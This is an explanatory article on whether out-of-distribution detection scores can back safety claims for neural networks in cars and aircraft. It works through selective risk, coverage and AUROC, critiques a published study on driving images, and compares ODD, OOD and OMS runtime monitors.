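# Can out-of-distribution detection scores support safety claims for neural networks in safety-critical systems?

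## What a rejection score measures and what a safety claim asserts

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection techniques recognise inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Engineers use them mostly with deep neural networks (DNNs), which are many-layered models that learn from examples. A DNN may label each part of a car's camera image as road, vehicle or pedestrian, or sort hospital scans into healthy and diseased. A wrong output in these settings can hurt somebody, and nobody can collect training examples of everything a camera or scanner will record. An OOD detector gives each input a score that should rise with the input's unfamiliarity, and rejects inputs whose scores pass a threshold. The system then acts only on the predictions that remain.

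Experiments often find fewer errors among accepted predictions than among all predictions. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023), a doctoral thesis that draws on a study of driving images, proposes that safety engineers set requirements on a network in terms of this reduction. Whether the reduction can support a claim that a car is safe depends on what the measurement counts and what the claim asserts.

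### Confident outputs on unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary image classifier has no output for "none of these". Its last layer computes one number z per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest p becomes the prediction, and people commonly read that p as the network's confidence. If a network trained only on images of animals is given a photograph of a sofa, its p values still add up to 1, and one of them is still the largest. The formula doesn't measure how well the image fits any class in absolute terms, because it depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 7 give the first class 95%, and so do logits of −10 and −13.

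The exponential also makes high values easy to reach. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which much of the field builds on, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its confidence in the digit it chose averaged 91%. Later networks behave similarly. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a conventionally trained network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Its mean top-class confidence was 98.0% on familiar test images, 84.2% on photographs of house numbers and 86.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. A detector can use this drop of 12 to 14 points, but a person who saw only a confidence of 84% would have no reason to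 suspect that the network had labelled a house number as a frog or a truck.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's highest softmax value tends to 1 as an input is scaled up. These networks are very common and are built from units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in a single region, where the logit of class k equals α(vₖ·x) + aₖ for fixed weights vₖ and a fixed constant aₖ. The top class's lead over every other class then grows in proportion to α, so its softmax value tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two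 classes have identical weights in that region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly cover images. To test the construction on images, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The network still assigned more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the resulting images. The researchers point out that a rule rejecting only low-confidence outputs will accept such inputs.

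### From a score to a system that can abstain

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest softmax value as the score, on the idea that a network may be confident on strange inputs but still more confident on familiar ones. For the digit classifier that had 91% confidence on noise, the score was higher for a randomly chosen digit image than for a random noise image about nine times in ten. The score did far worse when the unfamiliar inputs were close to the training data. For a network that tags parts of speech in newspaper text, it ranked newspaper text above weblog text 61% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. Other scores don't rely on softmax values. Those in Henriksson's thesis include the distance between an input's internal representation and those of the training data, and the error that a second network makes when it compresses and rebuilds an image.

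Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard formal description of a system that can abstain. It is a pair (f, g), where f is the classifier and g(x) is 1 when the system accepts the input x and 0 when it abstains. With an OOD score s and a threshold t, g(x) = 1 when s(x) ≤ t. Many papers, including theirs, use a confidence score instead, for which high values mean "accept"; negating one kind of score gives the other. Only how the score ranks the inputs matters, so a score can be useless as a probability and still work well as a filter.

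In an invented example, a network has learned to classify road users from daytime photographs. Testers give it 900 daytime images, which count as in-distribution, and 100 images taken at night or in fog, which count as out-of-distribution (OOD). The OOD images still show cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so the network can classify them correctly. OOD is the positive class, so a "true positive" is an OOD image that the detector rejects.

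| | Rejected | Accepted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images (OOD) | 80 true positives (30 classified correctly, 50 wrongly) | 20 false negatives (10 correctly, 10 wrongly) | 100 |
| Familiar images | 90 false positives (65 correctly, 25 wrongly) | 810 true negatives (790 correctly, 20 wrongly) | 900 |
| All images | 170 (95 correctly, 75 wrongly) | 830 (800 correctly, 30 wrongly) | 1,000 |

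The counts outside the brackets form the confusion matrix of the detector. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false rejection rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it rejects, 90 of 900, or 10%. Neither rate depends on whether the classifier was right.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the detection rate against the false rejection rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input has a higher score than a randomly drawn in-distribution one, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that 81,000 of the example's 90,000 such pairs are ordered correctly. The table gives only one point on the curve, and detectors with an AUROC anywhere from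 0.72 to 0.98 could have produced it.

So an AUROC does not measure performance at the threshold a system will use. The untreated CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.85 against house numbers, but a "false positive rate" of 78% at a "true positive rate" of 95%. They appear to treat familiar images as the positive class. If so, the network's detection rate, in the convention used above, was 22% at a false rejection rate of 5%. Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, and the choice changes these rates but not the AUROC.

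Coverage and selective risk describe what reaches the rest of the system. Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions the system accepts, here 830 of 1,000, or 83%. Selective risk is the error measured on accepted predictions only. If the error is simply the share of wrong classifications, the example gives 30 of 830, or 3.6%, against 105 of 1,000, or 10.5%, for the network without a detector. In the notation of Geifman and El-Yaniv, for inputs x with true labels y drawn from a distribution P and a loss ℓ that counts the error,

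coverage = E[g(x)]  and  selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage,

where E is the average over P. Other losses are possible: for networks that label every pixel, Henriksson takes one minus the overlap between the predicted and the true regions. Each threshold gives one pair of values, and together the pairs trace a risk–coverage curve. A designer can then fix a target risk and look for the greatest coverage, or fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk; *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both versions of the problem.

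The fall from 10.5% to 3.6% is a real gain, since rejecting 170 images at random would have left the error rate at about 10.5%. But rejection and error were only loosely related, as the counts in brackets show. The network had classified 95 of the 170 rejected images correctly, so more than half of the rejections discarded a correct answer. Of the 30 errors that got through, 20 were on familiar daytime images, which the confusion matrix counts as successes of the detector. Even a detector with an AUROC of 1, rejecting all of the unfamiliar images and nothing else, would have left 45 errors among 900 accepted images, or 5.0%. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes an ideal score for abstaining as one that ranks all correct predictions above all incorrect ones. Such a score would have left no errors at 83% coverage, because the 170 rejected images would have included all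 105 errors.

Selective risk, unlike the detection rate, also depends on the mix of images. If half of the 1,000 images had been taken at night or in fog, and the network, the threshold and the behaviour on each kind of image were unchanged, the detection rate would still be 80% and the false rejection rate 10%. But coverage would fall to 55%, and the error on accepted predictions would rise from 3.6% to 11.1%, because the system would accept 100 unfamiliar images and get half of them wrong.

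### What a safety claim asserts

A safety claim asserts that a whole system, used in a stated domain, will cause harm no more often than a tolerable rate for as long as it is in use. The rate might be measured in serious injuries per million hours of driving. Somebody has to choose the tolerable rate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of the field from a safety-engineering standpoint, notes that the way of deciding when a system is acceptably safe varies widely with the domain and the applicable standards.

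Selective risk is measured in errors per accepted image, and converting it to injuries per hour requires several further facts. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If 3% of all images were both accepted and wrong, as in the example, the car would act on about 1,080 wrong classifications every hour. Selective risk counts these errors equally, however much harm they cause. Most might be harmless, such as a van classified as a car or a pedestrian missed in one image and detected in the next, a tenth of a second later. Missing one pedestrian in thirty consecutive images could be fatal, but would add only thirty errors to the count.

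Safety engineers have their own terms for the pieces of such a claim, and four of them are needed to follow the dispute.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car not slowing down for a pedestrian whom its software has labelled as road. Under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation can arise and how well someone could still control it. The rating determines how much risk reduction the design needs.

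The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. Safety claims hold only relative to the ODD, and Hodge and colleagues stress that nobody can assume the guarantees still apply outside it.

A fallback is what the system does when it rejects a prediction or leaves its domain, such as braking, relying on another sensor or calling a human. With today's driver-assistance functions, the driver is the fallback. A highly automated car has to provide its own. Rejecting a prediction lowers the danger only if the fallback is safer than acting on the prediction.

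A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The requirements for each component, including any DNN, are derived from the hazards of the whole system. Someone must approve the case before deployment, and the operator must keep it valid afterwards, because roads, sensors and habits change over a vehicle's life.

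The boundary of the ODD differs from the boundary of what a network has learned. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a detector of traffic signs for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training set may contain too few examples for the network to learn it. Another European sign may have enough examples, yet the network may still fail to recognise it because of how its developers tuned the training. The safety claim requires the car to cope with both European signs, but a score that measures only distance from the training data may not flag the second.

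### The disputed inference

Anyone who offers OOD scores as evidence of safety must infer a claim about harm from numbers like those in the table. This inference has five steps.

1. The score ranks errors. Inputs that the network gets wrong tend to have higher OOD scores than inputs that it gets right.
2. Rejection lowers the measured risk. On a test set, the error on accepted predictions is smaller than the error on all predictions.
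3. The lower risk holds in operation. The inputs that the system meets in its ODD, over its time in use, yield about the same selective risk as the test set did.
4. The remaining errors and the rejections are tolerable. Accepted errors, together with whatever the fallback does after each rejection, cause harm no more often than the claim allows.
5. So the network may be used in the system, within the stated domain.

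Anyone with labelled test images can check the first two steps, and the results can differ for each network and score. Shin and Kim report that detectors designed to find OOD inputs are consistently worse than a classifier's plain softmax confidence at ranking that classifier's errors. The third step generalizes from the test set to real use. Coverage and selective risk are averages over one fixed distribution P, and the test set estimates them properly only if its images are independent draws from the distribution the system will face in use. That condition tends to fail, which is why OOD detection exists. The fourth step depends on facts that no image dataset contains, such as what the car does after a rejection and how often a wrong label ends in a collision.

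The main objection is that the measured reduction is an average, so it gives little information about missed inputs, which the detector accepts even though the network's output is wrong in a way that could cause harm. In the example, the error rate is 3.6% across all accepted predictions but 50% on the 20 unfamiliar images the detector accepted, and the system acts on those images without any warning.

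## The published argument from driving images

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) took the first two steps of this inference with photographs of real streets. They applied the score and the threshold to single pixels instead of whole images. In the abstract, they write that rejection can "drastically" reduce the risk of misclassification, even on datasets the networks had never seen. They add that the findings "will support legitimizing safety measures", their term for mechanisms that limit the effects of a network's errors, and will motivate the use of such measures in arguing that DNNs are safe for cars. The paper is a good place to examine the argument because they state their requirements as numbers and report the cases that did not meet them.

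The experiment was the last in a series of detector comparisons that Henriksson collected in his thesis. In 2019 the group proposed seven measures for comparing detectors, because earlier researchers had used different networks and datasets. They tested the measures on small photographs and on simulated highway scenes with and without fog. In *Performance analysis of out-of-distribution detection on trained neural networks* (2021), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues tracked three detectors through the training of four image classifiers. The detectors worked better as the classifiers became more accurate, then quickly got worse once the classifiers began to overfit, which means fitting the peculiarities of their training images. At worst, the detectors could no longer separate familiar images from random noise. The researchers concluded that changing a network's parameters can greatly affect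 OOD detection while barely affecting the network's predictions. A manufacturer that retrains a network would therefore have to test its detector again.

The group also changed how it compared detectors. At first it asked how many inputs a network must reject to regain its ordinary test accuracy, which penalised accurate networks because they had more to regain. From 2021 it fixed one level of performance for all networks and reported coverage at that level, as it later did with the driving images. In between, one paper used camera images of partly hidden pedestrians, and another described SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian emergency-braking system with a complete safety case. Looking back, Henriksson writes that the detectors did extraordinarily well on small images with a clear shift, but that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs grew more similar as the images became more realistic.

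### Scoring a pixel by its distance from a class

The three networks in the driving study perform semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. Two use the DeepLab v3+ design, one with a large network for extracting image features (ResNet101) and the other with a small network (MobileNet-v2). The third, PSPNet, also uses ResNet101. All three came pretrained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from mostly German cities. Its standard benchmark has nineteen classes.

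The score is the Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues had used it in 2018 to detect unfamiliar inputs to networks that classify whole images, and Henriksson and colleagues adapted it to single pixels. For each pixel, a network produces nineteen softmax values, written here as a vector o. The researchers ran each network on the Cityscapes training images and collected the vectors of pixels that it had labelled correctly. They took up to a million pixels for each class, and at most 10,000 pixels of a class from any one image. From the Nₖ vectors for class k they computed a mean and a covariance matrix:

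μₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σᵢ oᵢ  and  Sₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σᵢ (oᵢ − μₖ)(oᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ

For a new pixel, the predicted class k is the one with the largest value in o, and the score is the distance of o from that class:

d = √[(o − μₖ)ᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ (o − μₖ)]

The detector accepts the label if d is below a threshold ε. (The authors write in their conclusion that it accepts predictions "above" the threshold, but their algorithm does the opposite.)

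With a single output instead of nineteen, d would be the number of standard deviations between the pixel and the class mean. The covariance matrix also takes account of how the outputs vary together. Suppose that when a network is unsure about a pixel of road, its value for road usually falls and its value for pavement rises. Two pixels might both have a value of 0.8 for road, with the remaining 0.2 on pavement in one case and on person in the other. The largest softmax value is the same for both. But the second pixel has the larger Mahalanobis distance, because correctly labelled road pixels rarely have such outputs. (Since softmax values add up to 1, Sₖ has no ordinary inverse, and anyone who runs the method as written needs a substitute such as a pseudo-inverse.)

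The distance depends only on these nineteen outputs. If a network produces the same values for a pedestrian's dark coat as for a typical stretch of road, the coat gets the same small distance as the road, and the detector accepts the wrong label. Lee and colleagues measured distances in a network's inner layers, which can carry information about the image that the final outputs lack.

### Risk as missing overlap

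Intersection over union (IoU) compares the pixels that a network assigns to a class with the pixels that human annotators assigned to it. It divides the number of pixels in both groups by the number in either:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here true positives (TP) are pixels of the class that the network labelled correctly, false positives (FP) are pixels it wrongly assigned to the class, and false negatives (FN) are pixels of the class it labelled as something else. Suppose a pedestrian fills 100 pixels, and the network labels 90 pixels as pedestrian, 80 of them correctly. That makes 10 false positives and 20 false negatives, so the IoU is 80/110, or 73%. Henriksson and colleagues define risk as 1 − IoU, which is 27% here. If the image has 10,000 pixels and the network makes no other mistakes, only 30 pixels, or 0.3%, have the wrong label. A risk of 15% therefore does not mean that 15% of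 the pixels are wrong.

The paper assumes two illustrative requirements: the DNN shall not exceed 15% risk, and it shall maintain at least 50% coverage. Coverage here counts labelled pixels, not images. To check whether a network could meet both at once, the paper plots the risk–coverage curve using 60 values of the threshold.

The IoU figures for the unfiltered networks on the Cityscapes validation images match the networks' published mean IoU, which gives every class equal weight. If the figures after rejection use the same average, a network could reach an IoU of 90% on eighteen classes, never find a person, and still have a risk of 14.7%, which is within the limit.

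The risk calculation also excludes rejected pixels. If the detector rejects every pixel of a pedestrian, that pedestrian adds nothing to the risk. If the pedestrian is distant, coverage barely falls either, because the pedestrian fills so little of the image.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar streets

The researchers wanted to know whether networks trained in some cities would work in others, so they assembled six evaluation sets from labelled datasets with known locations. The 500 Cityscapes validation images come from German cities that do not appear in the training images. KITTI-360 comes from Karlsruhe, and both its training and validation parts were new to these networks. BDD100K comes mostly from the west and east coasts of the United States, with a small part from Israel. Audi's A2D2 comes from south-eastern Germany.

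Each table cell lists the risk before rejection, then the AUROC, then the coverage that remains once rejection has reduced the risk to 15%.

| Evaluation set (number of images) | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation (500) | 17.5%; 0.89; 99.2% | 20.0%; 0.88; 98.2% | 19.1%; 0.88; 98.7% |
| KITTI training (49,004) | 25.6%; 0.77; 94.6% | 28.3%; 0.73; 62.2% | 23.9%; 0.80; 98.3% |
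| KITTI validation (12,276) | 27.2%; 0.76; 86.2% | 29.1%; 0.72; 46.4% | 25.3%; 0.79; 93.5% |
| BDD100K, USA (3,281) | 53.1%; 0.63; 0.08% | 52.4%; 0.61; 0.06% | 42.6%; 0.73; 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel (362) | 54.9%; 0.61; 0.16% | 58.0%; 0.54; 0.01% | 42.7%; 0.69; 0.07% |
| A2D2 (41,277) | 40.6%; 0.64; 0.27% | 47.2%; 0.61; 0.01% | 31.2%; 0.69; 42.7% |

All three networks met both requirements on the Cityscapes validation images and the KITTI training images. Two met them on the KITTI validation images, where the third, DeepLab with MobileNet, fell just short of 50% coverage. No network met them on A2D2 or on either part of BDD100K. On BDD100K, reaching 15% risk meant rejecting more than 99% of the pixels.

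The AUROC in this table appears to measure how well the distance separates correctly labelled pixels from wrongly labelled ones. It was 0.91 to 0.92 on the Cityscapes training images, which contain nothing unfamiliar to detect. On the BDD100K images from Israel, it was 0.54 for DeepLab with MobileNet, barely better than chance. So the score ranked errors worst on the datasets where the networks made the most errors. This is unsurprising because the score depends only on the network's outputs, and the same shift that causes wrong labels can also make the score unreliable. But it is a serious problem for the safety argument, which relies on the detector most when the surroundings are unfamiliar.

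The results also show how choosing a network on familiar data can go wrong. PSPNet had the highest IoU on Cityscapes, so an engineer with only those images would have picked it. But DeepLab with ResNet did better than PSPNet on every other dataset.

### How drastic the reduction was

On the American images, rejecting half of the pixels reduced the best network's risk by about a third, from about 42.6% to 28.59%. On A2D2, it reduced the risk by about half, from about 31.2% to 15.24%, which just missed the requirement. With nothing rejected, the same network had a risk of 19.1% on the Cityscapes validation images of German streets, lower than its risk on the American images after half of the pixels were rejected.

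Rejecting half of the pixels at random would have left the risk on the American images at about 42.6%. A perfect ranking would have reduced it to zero, as long as the network had labelled at least half of the pixels correctly, which is very likely at this IoU. The Mahalanobis distance achieved about a third of that reduction. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure built on this comparison, the Prediction Rejection Ratio, which takes the whole rejection curve into account and equals 0 for random rejection and 100% for a perfect ranking. Reporting this ratio would have separated the quality of the detector from the difficulty of the dataset.

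The reductions on KITTI look much larger, but risk there is based on mean IoU, not the share of wrongly labelled pixels. The risk of DeepLab with ResNet on the KITTI training images fell from 23.9% to 15% while the network rejected fewer than 2% of the pixels. Rejecting 2% of the pixels can lower the share of wrongly labelled pixels by only about 2 percentage points, but it can change mean IoU much more, because a few stray pixels can halve the IoU of a class that covers little of the image. Mean IoU also doesn't show whether those pixels were a falsely detected cyclist in the car's path or the imprecise outline of a distant pole.

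"Drastically" fairly describes the result on KITTI by the paper's own measure, and perhaps the best network's result on A2D2, but not the result on BDD100K. The claim that the reduction extends to unseen datasets holds for streets near the training cities with labels made in the same style, but much less well elsewhere.

### Thresholds, labels and the meaning of "unfamiliar"

The authors set the 60 thresholds separately for each image, spacing them between its smallest and largest distances, then averaged the risk and coverage at each step over the whole dataset. They call this infeasible for online use, but say it yields the method's optimal performance. The halfway threshold is 4 in an image with distances from 1 to 7, but 31 in an image with distances from 1 to 61. No single distance therefore corresponds to a point on the published curves, yet a car needs a threshold set before the drive.

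Scaling the thresholds in this way also discards the most useful information an OOD score could provide, which is whether the whole scene is strange. If every distance in an image were ten times as large, the detector would still accept exactly the same pixels at each step. It is also unclear whether the procedure overstates the method's performance, as the authors suppose. A single threshold for all images could reject most of a difficult image and almost none of an easy one, which might lower the overall risk further.

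The researchers also used each dataset's labels to find which threshold met the requirement on that dataset. A safety engineer would have to set the threshold using one set of images and then test it on another. The published results do not include such a test. Statistical methods can bound the error at a threshold fixed in advance, but only under assumptions about future inputs.

On several datasets, PSPNet's risk curve rose in places as the detector became stricter, meaning that the accepted output got worse. The authors expected the risk to fall steadily and attribute the rise to overfitting, because the network was overconfident and the detector removed correct pixels instead of wrong ones. Neither of the two requirements rules this out, and the authors suggest adding one that would. Without it, an engineer who assumes that a stricter detector is always safer could make the system more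 dangerous by lowering the threshold.

The paper defines an evaluation set as in-distribution if some threshold satisfies both requirements, and as OOD otherwise. By this rule, the KITTI validation images are in-distribution for PSPNet and OOD for DeepLab with MobileNet. A2D2 would become in-distribution for DeepLab with ResNet if the limit were 15.3% instead of 15%. Under this definition, OOD status cannot explain a failure, because the data are classified as OOD as a result of the failure. The rule also needs a labelled dataset, so a car cannot apply it to the scene ahead. The paper acknowledges that difficulties remain for individual images.

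Part of the measured risk may come from disagreements about labels. A2D2 divides some broad classes into finer ones, and the study suggests merging its "drivable cobblestone" class with ordinary street. If a network labels cobblestones as road but the annotators gave them a separate class, the calculation may count an error that would make no difference to a driver. The networks did well on KITTI, whose annotators built on the Cityscapes scheme. Henriksson goes further in his thesis and writes that consistent annotation matters more than where or how the images were gathered. The study supports this only weakly, because BDD100K uses the same nineteen classes as the Cityscapes benchmark and had the worst results.

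BDD100K also differs in that some of its cameras don't face straight ahead and its scenes are composed differently. Because country, camera and annotation all changed between datasets, the experiment cannot separate their effects or show whether location matters. Henriksson and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason and recommend retraining the networks on images from several datasets.

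### Reading a requirement off the curve

In his thesis, Henriksson works through an example of how an engineer could use a risk–coverage curve. He gives the component three requirements:

- It shall reach an IoU of 95% for objects within 80 metres.
- It shall maintain 50% coverage within the ODD.
- In 99% of sequences of ten consecutive frames, from a camera that delivers ten frames a second, the IoU shall not fall below 80% in more than 20% of the frames.

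He then consults PSPNet's curve for the Cityscapes training images. Without a detector the risk is about 12%, so the network fails the first requirement and passes the second. Rejecting pixels until the risk reaches 5% reduces coverage to 62%, and the network now passes both. If the first requirement demanded an IoU of 98% instead, the risk would have to fall to 2%, and no threshold on the curve achieves that. The remaining options are to revise the requirement, train the network further or restrict the ODD. (Henriksson's formula for the risk after rejection omits the "1 −", so as printed it gives the IoU. His preceding formula and his curve both use 1 − IoU.)

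The failure to meet the 2% target is the most informative part of the example. If no threshold reaches it, some misclassified pixels lie as close to their predicted class as the most typical correct ones, and a stricter threshold can't remove them without removing nearly everything else. The detector misses these errors even on the images used to train the network and to compute the means and covariances for the distance, so there is little reason to expect better results on new images.

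The pass at 5% is weaker evidence than it appears. The requirement concerns objects within 80 metres, while the curve averages over whole images. The 38% of pixels that the detector rejects could include many of the pedestrians, since the coverage requirement does not specify which pixels the system has to keep. The third requirement, the only one about errors that persist from frame to frame, could not be tested because the dataset has no labels for consecutive frames.

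### What the authors claim for the method

Henriksson and colleagues draw more modest conclusions than their abstract might suggest. They point out that their two requirements apply to the DNN alone, and that the full perception system would have to meet stricter ones. They present the Mahalanobis distance as one measure among many in an iterative verification process, in which engineers find a system's weak points, improve it, and restrict the ODD where improvement fails. They also warn that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk, but only indicates that the prediction is uncertain and that the vehicle should proceed with caution.

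Henriksson adds in the thesis that the requirements are for research purposes only, that the experiments are too few to support a general conclusion, and that manufacturers should test the idea on large fleets of vehicles. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a function works as designed but its design is inadequate, and surveys of machine-learning safety recommend many techniques. Henriksson wants researchers to demonstrate such techniques on driving data before anybody recommends them, and he calls his own work a first step. In this sense, the study can legitimize further work on OOD detection as a safety measure, but it does not supply evidence that a particular car is safe, and its authors don't claim that it does.

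### Other tests of networks trained on Cityscapes

Several other groups have tested similar networks on unfamiliar streets, but none of the studies below combines the same score, networks and datasets. The closest study is *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024), by Williams, De Martini and colleagues. They trained networks on Cityscapes and measured how well various scores separated correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones on KITTI, BDD100K and new images from London, the New Forest and Scotland.

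| Score | AUROC on KITTI | AUROC on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance between internal features | 0.575 | 0.641 |
| Largest softmax value | 0.785 | 0.706 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.864 | 0.801 |
| The group's own method | 0.888 | 0.835 |

Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the combined output is. The group's own method also learns from unlabelled images of the new surroundings, so someone must collect those images before it can work there. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain softmax score on both datasets. Williams and colleagues used a different network and measured the distance in its inner layers, so their results do not refute those of Henriksson and colleagues. But Henriksson and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance only with rejecting nothing, and did not test whether a softmax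 threshold, which needs no covariance matrices, might have worked equally well.

Williams and colleagues also argue that trusting a wrong pixel label is usually more serious than doubting a correct one, because confident errors cause accidents while unneeded doubt mostly makes a robot slow and inefficient. They therefore prefer measures that give more weight to keeping errors out of the accepted pixels. They allow for exceptions such as map-making, where later processing can filter out errors by combining several views of a place.

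De Jorge and colleagues tested Cityscapes networks, including DeepLab v3+ with ResNet, on streets in India and on European streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Newer designs lost less accuracy than the ResNet ones, but their confidence scores were no more reliable. For all of the designs, the gap between confidence and actual accuracy grew about fortyfold between Cityscapes and the bad-weather images. Networks with a higher IoU also tended to be worse at distinguishing familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and a small ResNet-18 did best. In the Henriksson group's 2021 comparison, by contrast, detection improved along with accuracy. Both results may be correct, because the Henriksson group followed individual classifiers through their training, while de Jorge and colleagues compared finished segmentation networks of different designs. Still, an engineer can't assume that replacing a network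 with a more accurate one will also improve the detector.

Large pretrained networks have improved the ranking of errors considerably. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which one track allowed training only on Cityscapes. The tests included bad weather, raindrops on the lens, light flares and unknown kinds of objects. The winning team started from DINOv2, a vision network already pretrained on a vast collection of images. Its AUROC for separating correct from wrong pixels was 0.914 across these conditions, so networks trained on Cityscapes are not limited to the values near 0.6 found on BDD100K. Yet a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct pixels also accepted about 39% of the wrong ones. If 5% of all pixels were wrong, 2.1% of the accepted pixels would still be wrong.

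The competition also scored how well networks detected unknown objects separately from how well they detected their own errors on known ones. Another version of the winning team's network could detect 95% of the pixels of unknown objects while rejecting only 4.5% of other pixels. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of its correct labels on known classes, it also accepted 64% of its wrong ones, the worst result among the team's DINOv2 versions. Across all submissions, the organisers found no correlation between the combined scores for detecting unknown objects and those for labelling known ones with appropriate confidence.

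All of these experiments judge single pixels or whole images. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge regions, which are connected patches with the same predicted class. A region fails if it overlaps no real patch of its class. For each score, they rejected about a tenth of the regions in each image, so that no score could gain by rejecting more. For a DeepLab network on Cityscapes, one failure predictor had a slightly higher AUROC than another (0.8420 against 0.8375) but left slightly more failures among the accepted regions (24.7% against 24.5%). Its failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a third ranking. The differences are small, and the AUROC weights images differently from the failure rate, but the results illustrate why a score's benefit depends on the alternative it would replace.

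Counting regions comes closer to counting the objects a car could hit, because a phantom vehicle counts as a failure but a ragged outline does not. But it can still miss the worst errors. If a network labels a pedestrian as road, the pedestrian's pixels merge into a large region that overlaps real road, and that region counts as a success.

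## Deciding what the detector must catch and how to grade it

Designers can build a detector to reject inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD), inputs unlike the training data, or inputs on which this particular network errs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls the last kind out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs. The designers' choice determines whether it counts as a detector error to accept an image in which the network labels a pedestrian as road.

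### ODD, OOD and OMS

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried all three choices on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD covers approaches within three nautical miles of the runway and near the normal glide path, in clear daylight, with the whole runway in view. A monitor is any component that rejects inputs or predictions while the system is in use, so an OOD detector is one. The table lists what a perfect monitor would do under each choice for four hypothetical images given to such a network.

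| Invented image | ODD monitor | OOD detector | OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken five miles out; the network finds the runway | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| A desert runway, when all training runways lay in green country; the network finds it | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| The same desert runway; the network misses it | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| An ordinary runway; the network outlines the taxiway beside it | accepts | accepts | rejects |

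The OOD detector rejects a correct answer on the second image and accepts a wrong one on the fourth, even though on the fourth it works exactly as designed.

The OMS boundary is precise. If f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) the true answer, the network's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x), so anyone with labelled images can check which ones are in scope. In operation nobody knows Ω(x), so a monitor can only estimate the boundary. The boundary is also specific to one network, and retraining that network changes it.

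The OOD boundary is vaguer. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, and their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. Somebody has to decide at which step the photographs became OOD. After the first step the network still classified about four out of five correctly, so a detector that rejected them all would mostly discard correct answers. The boundary is clearer for objects of a class the network never learned, such as a dinosaur shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

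Dario and colleagues classify monitors by the information they use. An ODD monitor checks operating conditions, often with other sensors. For example, satellite positioning can establish the aircraft's distance from the runway, which may be hard to judge from the image. An OOD monitor examines only the input. They class a monitor that reads the network's internal features or outputs as an OMS monitor, because an anomaly there could come from a strange input or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly. By this rule, the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance, including the version in the driving study, are OMS monitors, even though their inventors proposed them for OOD detection.

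Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a reason to agree. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then gave it photographs of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance between its internal features separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network did not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for the two overlapped. Larger networks had a similar problem. Across fourteen networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, detectors using scores based on the final outputs accepted over 60% of OOD images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

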